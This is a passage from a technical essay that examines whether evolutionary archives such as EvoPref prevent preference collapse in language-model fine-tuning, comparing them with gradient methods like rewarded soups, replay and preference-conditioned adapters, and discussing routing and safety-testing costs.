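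EvoPref can blend an archived adapter with a member of the population, with the archived adapter contributing between 30% and 70%, but it never alters an archived adapter on its own. It therefore falls between the two cases that Ren and colleagues analysed. Unlike EvoPref's archive, theirs has no grid and keeps every solution that no other solution dominates.

These theorems compare evolutionary algorithms with one another, not with gradient descent. They use bit strings, which have no gradient to follow, and assume exact scores. An adapter has millions of continuous weights, its scores are estimates, and EvoPref evaluates only about 1,600 candidates in a run. The general point that carries over is that selecting by dominance or by a single score can discard solutions the search will need later. The theorems do not show that preference training has this structure, or that gradient training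 would fail if it did.

### Crowding distance with three objectives

EvoPref has three objectives, and crowding distance is much less reliable with three than with two. With two, sorting a layer by one objective also sorts it by the other in reverse, so a solution has the same neighbours in both lists. *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024) points out that this no longer holds with three or more, and that a solution can have a crowding distance of zero without being close to any other solution.

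For example, take seven solutions with scores of (5, 5, 5), (5, 2, 8), (5, 8, 2), (2, 5, 8), (8, 5, 2), (2, 8, 5) and (8, 2, 5). Each set of scores adds up to 15, so no solution dominates another. On each objective, three solutions tie at 5. If the sort puts (5, 5, 5) in the middle of each tie, its neighbours on each objective both score 5, so its crowding distance is zero. NSGA-II would remove it first, although every other solution differs from it by three points on two objectives.

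*Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) proves that this flaw can be severe. On a simple benchmark where every solution is a best trade-off, NSGA-II needs exponential time to find them all when there are three or more objectives. According to the paper, similar difficulties are likely on many other problems, including continuous ones. The related algorithms NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA replace crowding distance with other measures. Guo and colleagues found that removing crowding distance from EvoPref reduced coverage, so it still helped with three objectives. The proofs they cite are for two objectives and don't guarantee this benefit with three.

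### Lucky evaluations

An archive compares solutions by their measured scores, which for a language model are partly due to chance. Suppose harmlessness is the share of 256 responses that a classifier accepts, as in EvoPref. If the true share is 0.85, the measurement has a standard error of about 0.022. Among 20 equally good adapters competing for one cell, the highest measured score will be about 0.89 on average. A new adapter with a true score of 0.87 is better than all of them but has only about a one in six chance of scoring above 0.89.

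EvoPref also draws a new batch of prompts in each generation. The whole population answers the same batch, so comparisons within a generation are fair. But archived adapters keep their scores from earlier batches, and the published algorithm has no step that rescores them. An adapter scored on an easy batch can therefore keep its cell even when better adapters are scored on harder batches.

In a grid of scores, measurement noise also affects which cell an adapter lands in, so it can increase the number of occupied cells without adding diversity. An adapter whose three true scores all lie on the boundaries between cells could land in any of eight cells. Eight copies of it, each measured separately, could then count as eight different solutions.

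Measuring the archived adapters again would correct some of these errors, but it could also empty cells. An adapter that reached a high cell by luck would drop to a lower one, where it would have to compete with the adapter already there, and its old cell might be left empty. Guo and colleagues' conclusion that coverage cannot shrink therefore holds only for the scores recorded in the archive.

Larger batches reduce the noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts, which leaves time for only a quarter as many candidates. Robotics researchers have had the same problem. *Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (Wickman, Poudel and colleagues, 2023) describes MAP-Elites as limited to low-dimensional, deterministic settings. It contrasts MAP-Elites with PGA-MAP-Elites, a variant that uses gradients to steer solutions away from narrow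 peaks, where a small change causes a large drop in performance.

### Archives of texts, models and prompts

Several systems already combine archives with language models, but they store different things. Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF) applies MAP-Elites to creative writing. A language model writes variations on archived texts, rates their quality, and judges features, such as the sentiment of an opinion piece, that determine which cell of the archive each text goes in. The archive can therefore hold both favourable and unfavourable opinions. QDAIF doesn't change the model's weights, though, so someone who asks the model directly gets the same narrow range of answers as before.

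CycleQD evolves whole models by merging ones that developers have fine-tuned for different tasks. A model's score on one task serves as its quality, and its scores on the others decide its cell. CycleQD rotates which task measures quality. Because scores decide the cells, CycleQD's archive closely resembles EvoPref's, and it also cannot separate models with equal scores but different styles.

*Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds an archive of prompts for agents that act in a simulated environment. Each prompt contains editable rules about how to gather information, judge progress, act, and recover from failure. Its descriptor measures what share of the agent's actions gather information and how consistently the agent's actions advance the task instead of repeating or undoing earlier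 steps.

Xu and colleagues' system also chooses among the archived solutions. It monitors progress, and when the agent is stuck, it returns to the last checkpoint and switches to a prompt from a different part of the archive. They report higher success and efficiency than with representative baseline planners on an object-transport task. A stalled task is a clear signal to switch, but a chatbot that keeps offering the majority's opinion may get no such signal.

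The second part of the descriptor overlaps with quality, since a prompt that rarely advances the task is also unlikely to succeed. Some cells in the archive can therefore contain only poor prompts. How separate behaviour is from score depends on which features the designer picks.

### Species without an archive

Diverse Quality Species (DQS), a method by Wickman and colleagues, keeps competition local without an archive or a predefined grid. It divides a population of robot controllers into groups called species. The best controllers in each species survive, and the rest change through gradient updates.

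A separate network, the discriminator, looks at a state of the robot and guesses which species produced it. The training reward is

$$r + \lambda\big[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct species $z$ in state $s$, $p(z)$ is that species' share of the population, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of diversity. With ten equal species, the bonus is zero if the discriminator can only guess at random and $\log 10$, about 2.30, if it is certain and correct. Each species therefore gains by reaching states that the others do not.

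Wickman and colleagues tested DQS on four simulated robots. They report that it found better controllers in fewer trials than other quality-diversity algorithms, with a comparable variety of behaviour. These were small control problems, not language models, but DQS produced a diverse population using gradients and no archive. Like every method that rewards distinguishability, it may find differences that users don't care about.

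### Stored solutions in gradient training

An archive can also support gradient training of a single model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph. They call each distinct solution a mode. The program that checks each answer also identifies its mode, so no judge has to decide whether two answers really differ.

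They measure diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different modes. If a share $q_c$ of the correct answers use mode $c$, this chance is $1 - \sum_c q_c^2$. It is 0.5 for an even split between two modes and 0.18 for a 90:10 split. The measure is calculated only from correct answers, so it does not rise merely because a model becomes more accurate. Standard training lowered diversity in 14 of 15 comparisons with a 3-billion-parameter model.

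Their explanation builds on Sinha and colleagues' analysis of how likelier outcomes gain probability faster. They add that once a mode has become rare, it seldom appears in the model's own samples, so its loss is hard to reverse. Their remedy is to store one correct example of each mode the first time it appears and to keep training on the stored examples. For a prompt $x$ with $m$ stored examples, the additional loss is

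$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{-\log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}{T_j},$$

where $y_j$ is one of the stored examples and $T_j$ is its length in tokens. Every mode has equal weight. If the model has found one solution 15 times and another once, it still practises each of them equally often.

The store of examples works much like an archive whose descriptor is the identity of the solution. It has one cell per mode, but the example in a cell is never replaced, because all the stored examples are correct and none is better than another. MAP-Elites would use the examples as parents for new solutions, whereas here they are training data for a single model, which learns the different solutions without a population.

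d'Aliberti and colleagues added replay to two reinforcement learning methods, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, and call the MaxRL version Re:Max. They tested three models with up to 3 billion parameters on five kinds of problem. Averaged over the five, replay improved both diversity and the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts. On harder graph problems, it raised the effective number of modes from 1.04 to 1.55 with Dr. GRPO and from 1.13 to 1.48 with MaxRL. The test problems were not in the training set, so the models were not simply reciting stored answers.

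Storing the modes mattered, and so did replaying them equally often. When the researchers instead replayed each mode as often as the model had found it, the model kept about 0.6 fewer modes per graph problem than with equal replay. Accuracy averaged over all five kinds of problem was about the same either way.

A KL penalty towards the original model also preserved diversity, but on average it lowered accuracy more than replay did. The penalty can preserve only the variety in the original model, whereas replay depends on training to discover the modes it preserves. On two of the five kinds of problem, the original model was varied enough for the penalty to do better than replay.

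The same limit would matter for minority opinions. A model that suggests tea once in 4,800 responses has about a 2.6% chance of producing it in 128 samples, the number drawn per prompt in these experiments. An archive would have to capture the answer early in training, before its probability fell that far. Preference training also has no program that can identify an opinion, so a language model or a person would have to label each response, and someone would have to decide whether to train equally on every opinion.

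## Whether an archive avoids collapse, premise by premise

The argument that an archive avoids preference collapse has five premises:

1. Collapse comes from following a single trajectory through weight space.
2. The archive's cells correspond to preferences that people hold.
3. The search reaches those cells.
4. The archive keeps what the search finds.
5. What the archive keeps reaches users.

If collapse has causes other than a single trajectory, an archive might still help, but so might a change to gradient training. If any of the other premises is false, some preferences go unserved no matter how full the archive is.

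### A single trajectory

Guo and colleagues report that 23% of the adapters in their final archives had combinations of scores that no gradient run visited. This is good evidence that the gradient runs missed those combinations, but little in their objective pushed them there. Each run optimised one loss, while the evolutionary search looked for trade-offs between three scores.

Using a population made little difference on its own. Guo and colleagues also ran the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), an evolutionary algorithm, on a weighted sum of the same three scores. It covered 72.5% of the prompt clusters, compared with 70.0% for ORPO and 82.5% for EvoPref. Most of EvoPref's advantage over ORPO therefore appeared only when the search had several objectives and kept a set of solutions.

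Some populations also follow a single trajectory. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with evolution strategies, which need no backpropagation. Each step makes $N$ copies of the model, adds random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to all the weights of copy $n$, and scores the copies. If $Z_n$ is a copy's reward in standard deviations above the average, the weights $\theta$ change by

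$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The model moves towards noise that raised the reward and away from noise that lowered it. The copies are then of no further use, and the next step starts from one model again. If a single trajectory were enough to cause collapse, this method would collapse too.

Collapse also has causes that remain under any optimiser, such as a small beta or one-sided labels. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that one model with one default behaviour cannot suit everybody, so developers need several objectives or models. But gradient training can optimise for several objectives and produce several models.

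### Cells and preferences

Two of EvoPref's three scores reflect disagreement about what people want from a model. For example, some people want a frank answer to a question about drug doses and others want a cautious one, so an archive that holds both kinds of adapter can serve both groups. The third score, honesty, measures accuracy on 100 questions about common misconceptions. Few people want a model to repeat more misconceptions, so a low-honesty cell holds a worse model rather than one that serves a neglected group.

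None of the scores measures tastes or opinions. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model, and if that model has learned pooled preferences, it could give a lower score to an adapter that suits a minority taste. The archive would then store that adapter among those that are simply less helpful.

Changing an archive's descriptor may be easy, but the number of cells grows quickly as the descriptor covers more opinions. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a thesis by EvoPref's first author, measures coverage on a grid of 75 behaviours, and a language model could label the opinions in each adapter's responses. Ten yes-or-no opinions would need 1,024 cells, more than EvoPref's grid has, and twenty would need over a million. Hegde, Zentner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generating Behaviorally Diverse Policies with Latent Diffusion Models* that the number of solutions to store rises exponentially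 with the number of features.

Scores from separate reward models, each fitted to one group of raters, might be a better descriptor. An adapter in the cell for "high score from tea drinkers" would then correspond to a preference that people hold. Fitting these models requires the same records of raters' identities as group-aware gradient training.

### Reaching the cells

EvoPref evaluates about 1,600 candidates, and each adapter has about 6.8 million weights. A random step in a space that large is almost at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. The best aligned of 1,600 random steps would have a cosine similarity of about 0.0013 with that direction. If a preference required one particular change to the weights, random mutation would make very little progress towards it.

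Guo and colleagues offer a calculation to show that their search is large enough. With $\mu T = 1{,}600$ candidates, $g^m = 1{,}000$ cells and about $c = 4$ cells for each preference mode, they put the expected share of modes found at no less than

$$1 - e^{-\mu T/(g^m c)},$$

and say that this predicts about 80%, close to the coverage they observed. With those numbers, however, the formula gives 33%. It gives 80% only if $c$ is left out. A mode that occupies four cells should also be easier to hit than a mode with one, so $c$ ought to multiply the exponent, which would give 99.8%.

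A more basic problem is that the calculation is based on each candidate landing in a random cell. If that were so, 1,600 candidates would fill about 800 of the 1,000 cells, but EvoPref's archives held 187 adapters on average. The calculation's agreement with the observed coverage is therefore not evidence that the search works as described.

Experiments give the premise better support. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per step to fine-tune models with billions of weights. On Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, they raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while GRPO reached at most 32.5%. They suggest that so few copies may be enough because fine-tuning depends on only a few effective directions in weight space.

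Their search was still much longer than EvoPref's. It ran for 500 steps on Countdown, or 15,000 candidates, and every candidate contributed to the same model, while EvoPref had fewer than nine candidates for each cell it filled. A small search can achieve more if it starts from gradient training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains adapters with gradients, then breaks them into fixed directions and evolves only the strength of each.

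The strongest evidence for the premise comes from *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026). Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often the noise improved performance on a task by at least a given margin. Such improvements were more common in larger models. They also tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, and the changes that helped most with one task tended to make the model worse at others.

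RandOpt is a training method based on this. It tries thousands of random changes, keeps the best 50 or so, and takes a majority vote of their answers. With the same training compute, it matched or beat PPO and GRPO in most of the paper's tests.

If useful variants are that common, a short search could find many of them. Suppose one random change in 1,000 produced an adapter that suited a particular group. Then 1,600 tries would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one. If the figure were one in 10,000, the chance would be about 15%. Nobody has measured this frequency for opinions, since the tasks in *Neural Thickets* mostly had right answers, such as mathematics and programming.

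Some of the improvements also came from formatting or chance. On school maths problems, RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points by putting answers in the expected format and 12.3 by solving problems the original model had got wrong. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 random changes per model, selected the best 20, and tested them on new questions. It found lasting improvements in 12 of 18 models, and on average only a fifth of the selected changes still helped. An archive that selects adapters on one batch of prompts can likewise end up with adapters that did well on that batch by chance.

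Gan and Isola conclude that gradient descent, evolution and random guessing all work after enough pretraining. This makes it more plausible that EvoPref's search can reach different cells, but weakens the case that escaping collapse requires evolution.

### Keeping what the search finds

An archived adapter is a file, so its behaviour does not fade as training continues. This is an advantage over a single model still in training, where an answer that has become rare may never return. However, lucky scores weaken this protection.

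An adapter can also lose abilities that the search doesn't measure. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies were competitive with GRPO on the task being trained but progressively damaged existing skills. For the same number of updates, the weights moved about 1,000 times further than under GRPO. EvoPref's mutations also change every weight in an adapter. If an offspring loses some arithmetic ability but scores slightly better on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, it can replace an adapter that still had that ability.

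The evidence on forgetting is mixed. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers, evolution strategies, even without a KL penalty, kept it closer to the original than GRPO did at a similar reward. That experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts, so it provides little evidence about broad skills. A developer could reduce the risk of forgetting by admitting an adapter to the archive only if it also passes a test of general ability.

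The archive is also tied to one base model, so a developer who replaces that model has to run the search again.

### Reaching users

Even a perfect archive has no effect on users until an operator decides which adapter to use for each person. If the operator picks one adapter for everybody, users get the variety within that adapter but none of the diversity between policies.

Guo and colleagues propose choosing an adapter by context. This could improve the answers, but two people who ask the same question in the same context would get the same adapter, even if they want opposite things.

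Suppose 60% of the public want coffee, 30% want tea and 10% want juice, and the archive has three adapters, one that always suggests coffee, one that always suggests tea and one that always suggests juice. Suppose the operator also has a router, a program that guesses each person's favourite from earlier messages, and that it guesses correctly 70% of the time and picks each of the two wrong drinks 15% of the time.

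| How the operator serves the adapters | Coffee / tea / juice suggested (%) | People who get their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee adapter for everybody | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60% |
| Random, with equal weights | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33% |
| Random, with weights of 60/30/10 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 46% |
| Router that always follows its guess | 48 / 31.5 / 20.5 | 70% |
| Router that serves as many people as possible | 68.5 / 31.5 / 0 | 72% |
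| Router that knows everybody's favourite | 60 / 30 / 10 | 100% |

As in the earlier two-drink example, choosing at random in the public's proportions satisfies fewer people than always suggesting coffee. If the operator permanently assigns each person an adapter, 90% of the people who get the juice adapter don't want juice.

The right weights are also hard to find when adapters are less predictable. Suppose each adapter suggests its main drink 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Weights of 60/30/10 would produce 52% coffee, 31% tea and 17% juice. To get 60/30/10, the operator would have to use the coffee adapter 71% of the time, the tea adapter 29%, and the juice adapter never. The same adapters would behave differently on another question, so the weights would have to change too.

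Sampling evenly from an archive does not solve this. In EvoPref's archives, 34% of the adapters put helpfulness first, 28% put safety first, and the rest were balanced. Those shares depend on how many cells the search filled in each region, not on how many people want each kind of model.

The router that serves the most people never suggests juice. When it guesses "juice", there is a 44% chance that the person wants coffee and only a 34% chance that they want juice, because coffee drinkers are so much more common, so suggesting coffee serves more people. The archive still has its juice adapter, but nobody sees its output. In this example, the router's guesses must be right more than 75% of the time before suggesting juice serves more people than suggesting coffee.

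More information about the user would help, but collecting it takes effort. To identify one adapter among 187 equally likely ones, a system needs at least eight yes-or-no answers, or about 27 if each answer is reliable only 80% of the time. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) mentions one method that infers preferences from prompts and another that asks users to compare responses. The paper's own method assumes the preferences are already known.

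Combining the adapters' answers requires no router but can bring the collapse back. RandOpt's majority vote works well when there is one right answer, but in a vote weighted by the public's preferences, coffee would win every time. An Overton response that lists all three drinks would avoid this, but a single model can learn to write one without an archive.

### Distilling an archive into one model

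A developer could replace the many adapters with one model trained to reproduce them all, with an input that selects the behaviour. Hegde and colleagues did this for simulated robots, starting with an archive of small neural networks that each made a robot move in a different way. They compressed the networks' weights into short codes, then trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step, to generate a code for any requested way of moving. A decoder turned the code back into a working network.

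The result took up a thirteenth of the space and kept 98% of the original reward and 89% of the coverage. Users could also describe in words how they wanted it to move. But rare behaviours can be lost even when the average reward stays at 98% of the original, and the missing 11% of coverage could matter a great deal if it contained what a minority wanted.

This method would be hard to apply to EvoPref. Each adapter has 6.8 million weights, while the largest of the robot networks had about 48,000. Hegde and colleagues also note that diffusion models need large datasets, and an archive of 187 adapters is a very small dataset.

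Training on the adapters' responses is more practical. Gan and Isola sampled 25,000 responses from their best 50 models and fine-tuned the original model on the responses to the harder questions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school maths rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% that the 50 models achieved by voting. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it rose from 79.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for voting.

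The distilled model has no input for choosing among the 50. For preferences, the developer would need to label each adapter's responses, much as MODA numbers its modes, and would still have to match users to labels.

Distillation is also relevant to what causes collapse. The final model learns by gradient descent, so if it reproduces the archive, one gradient-trained model can hold many solutions. This would not show that gradient descent could have found those solutions without the archive.

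### Gradient-trained alternatives

A fair comparison with EvoPref would let gradient training use several objectives and produce more than one behaviour. The simplest way is to train as many models as the archive holds solutions, each on a different weighting of the rewards. The 28 DPO runs in *The Deterministic Horizon* do not test this, because they differed only in their random seeds. Training a large set would also take a lot of compute. If 187 runs shared the 48 GPU-hours that EvoPref used, each would get about 15 minutes on one GPU.

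Rewarded soups need far fewer runs. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then average their weights. With two models, the result is

$$\theta(\lambda) = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2,$$

and moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 shifts the balance from one reward to the other without further training. To choose $\lambda$ for a user, the operator tries several values and keeps the one that scores best on that user's own reward. The user's preferences must therefore be known here as well.

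Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B adapters to summarise text, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared soups from two runs with models trained separately on many weightings of the two rewards. Their metric was the area between each method's best trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike with the usual hypervolume. Soups scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for the separately trained models, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186. Soups from two runs therefore scored close to a set of models that took much more compute to train.

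*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) objects that soups require the developer to store one model per reward and compute a new average for every new preference. *One Model for All* (2026) raises a similar objection about the resources required. Adapters need much less storage, but a single model that takes the preference weights as an input also avoids the separate training runs.

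Such preference-conditioned policies come in two main kinds. As *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, some put the preference weights in the prompt, while others use them to alter the model's own weights. Karouzos and Aletras take the second approach in LambdaMix, which has one adapter per reward. For a preference vector $\lambda$, a weight matrix becomes

$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_t \lambda_t B_t A_t,$$

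where $W_0$ is the frozen matrix, $B_tA_t$ is the adapter for reward $t$, $r$ is the adapters' rank and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. During training, the same $\lambda$ decides how to mix the adapters and how much each reward counts. A rewarded soup mixes adapters that have never worked together, whereas LambdaMix trains them in many different mixtures.

Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with ten specialists (two sets of five), each trained on a fixed weighting, and with several other conditioned policies and ways of merging adapters, including interpolation. On Qwen3.5-9B, with equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness, LambdaMix scored higher on both than all ten specialists. Changing the weights moved its helpfulness score over a range of 1.93 and its harmlessness score over a range of 1.98. The most responsive of the other conditioned policies, which put the weights in the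 prompt, had ranges of 0.30 and 0.38.

On this task and on one that combined maths with formatting instructions, LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than every conditioned or merged rival on all four models tested. In the helpfulness and harmlessness test, a method that routes among adapters did better on one model, Olmo 3 7B. Some of LambdaMix's advantage in hypervolume over the specialists could come from testing it at eleven settings when each set of specialists had five models, but that doesn't explain how a single setting beat all ten specialists.

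These results show that gradient training can produce a wide choice of trade-offs, and LambdaMix did so in one run. They do not show that it beats an evolved archive, because neither study included one, and Guo and colleagues did not include soups or conditioned policies among their baselines. Soups and conditioned policies also share EvoPref's difficulty with opinions, since adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness does not help a tea drinker unless one of the rewards represents tea drinkers.

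### Interpolation and non-convex trade-offs

Guo and colleagues argue that rewarded soups reach only "convex Pareto regions", while evolution can also find non-convex ones. A trade-off lies in a non-convex region if no available solution dominates it but its scores fall below a straight line between those of two other solutions.

The argument fails because interpolating between two models' weights does not, in general, interpolate between their scores. Suppose a model has one adjustable weight, $t$, between 0 and 1, and its two scores are $t^2$ and $(1-t)^2$. One specialist has $t = 1$ and scores (1, 0), and the other has $t = 0$ and scores (0, 1). At $t = 0.5$ the scores are (0.25, 0.25), well below the straight line between the specialists' scores. Interpolating the weights covers every value of $t$ from 0 to 1, so it finds the whole non-convex front.

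Training on a weighted sum of the rewards does miss this point. At any weighting, one of the specialists has a sum of at least 0.5, while the middle model has 0.25. But this limitation comes from adding the rewards together, and a different formula removes it. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, maximise

$$u = -\tau \log \sum_k \exp\!\Big(\frac{\omega_k (I_k - f_k)}{\tau}\Big),$$

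where $f_k$ is the score on objective $k$, $I_k$ is an ideal score, $\omega_k$ is the weight on that objective and $\tau$ is a smoothing constant. When $\tau$ is small, this amounts to minimising the largest weighted shortfall. With ideal scores of 1 and equal weights, each specialist falls short by 1 on one objective, and the middle model by only 0.75 on both, so the middle model wins. The formula is smooth, so gradient methods can use it.

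Kubo and colleagues also show that non-convex regions can disappear when policies may act at random. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they use the known result that the average scores of all such policies form a convex set. In the example, choosing each specialist half the time gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middle model on both scores. A single language model can make the same random choice if its adapter is flexible enough. Their proofs do not cover neural networks, but on eight control tasks their single conditioned policy had the best average rank for hypervolume.

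A model that is fully safe half the time and unsafe the other half may have a better average safety score than one that is always moderately cautious, yet be much worse. EvoPref's archive would not detect this difference, because it also sorts adapters by average scores.

A soup of two adapters can only reach points on a single line through weight space, and a soup of three can only reach points in a triangle, so soups miss any better adapter that lies elsewhere. This limitation has nothing to do with convexity. Evolution can search outside these regions, but whether it finds anything better has to be tested. For two rewards, soups nearly tie with separately trained models, which suggests that they lose little.

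### The cost of checking many models

Guo and colleagues accept that the search could produce harmful adapters and that operators must inspect the archive before using it. To be 95% confident that a model gives a dangerous response less than once in 1,000 prompts, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure, or about 560,000 responses across 187 adapters. To be 95% confident about all the adapters at once, the tester would need about 8,200 prompts for each, or 1.5 million responses in total.

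Adapters on the same base model will share some faults, so a problem found in one may also be in the others. Each adapter also has different random changes, so it needs its own tests even if another adapter passes. The tests also need to cover abilities that the search did not score, since Gan and Isola found that changes which help with one task often harm another.

An operator can save effort by checking only the adapters that users will receive. In the drinks example, checking three is enough. But serving fewer adapters means serving fewer preferences, so an operator who checks only three of the 187 adapters cannot count the rest as available variety.

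Soups and conditioned policies have a similar problem, because they allow any setting between the extremes, and averaging two safe adapters does not guarantee a safe result. In Karouzos and Aletras's tests on Qwen3.5-9B, raising the weight on harmlessness never lowered the average harmlessness score from one setting to the next. This regularity makes it more reasonable to test only a few settings, perhaps eleven, which would require 33,000 responses. However, the frequency of rare dangerous responses may not follow the average score.

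Routing by user is also risky because people can imitate users who are given a less cautious adapter to get it themselves. Every adapter the operator serves therefore has to be safe enough for anyone who might reach it, which rules out some of the trade-offs the archive was built to preserve.
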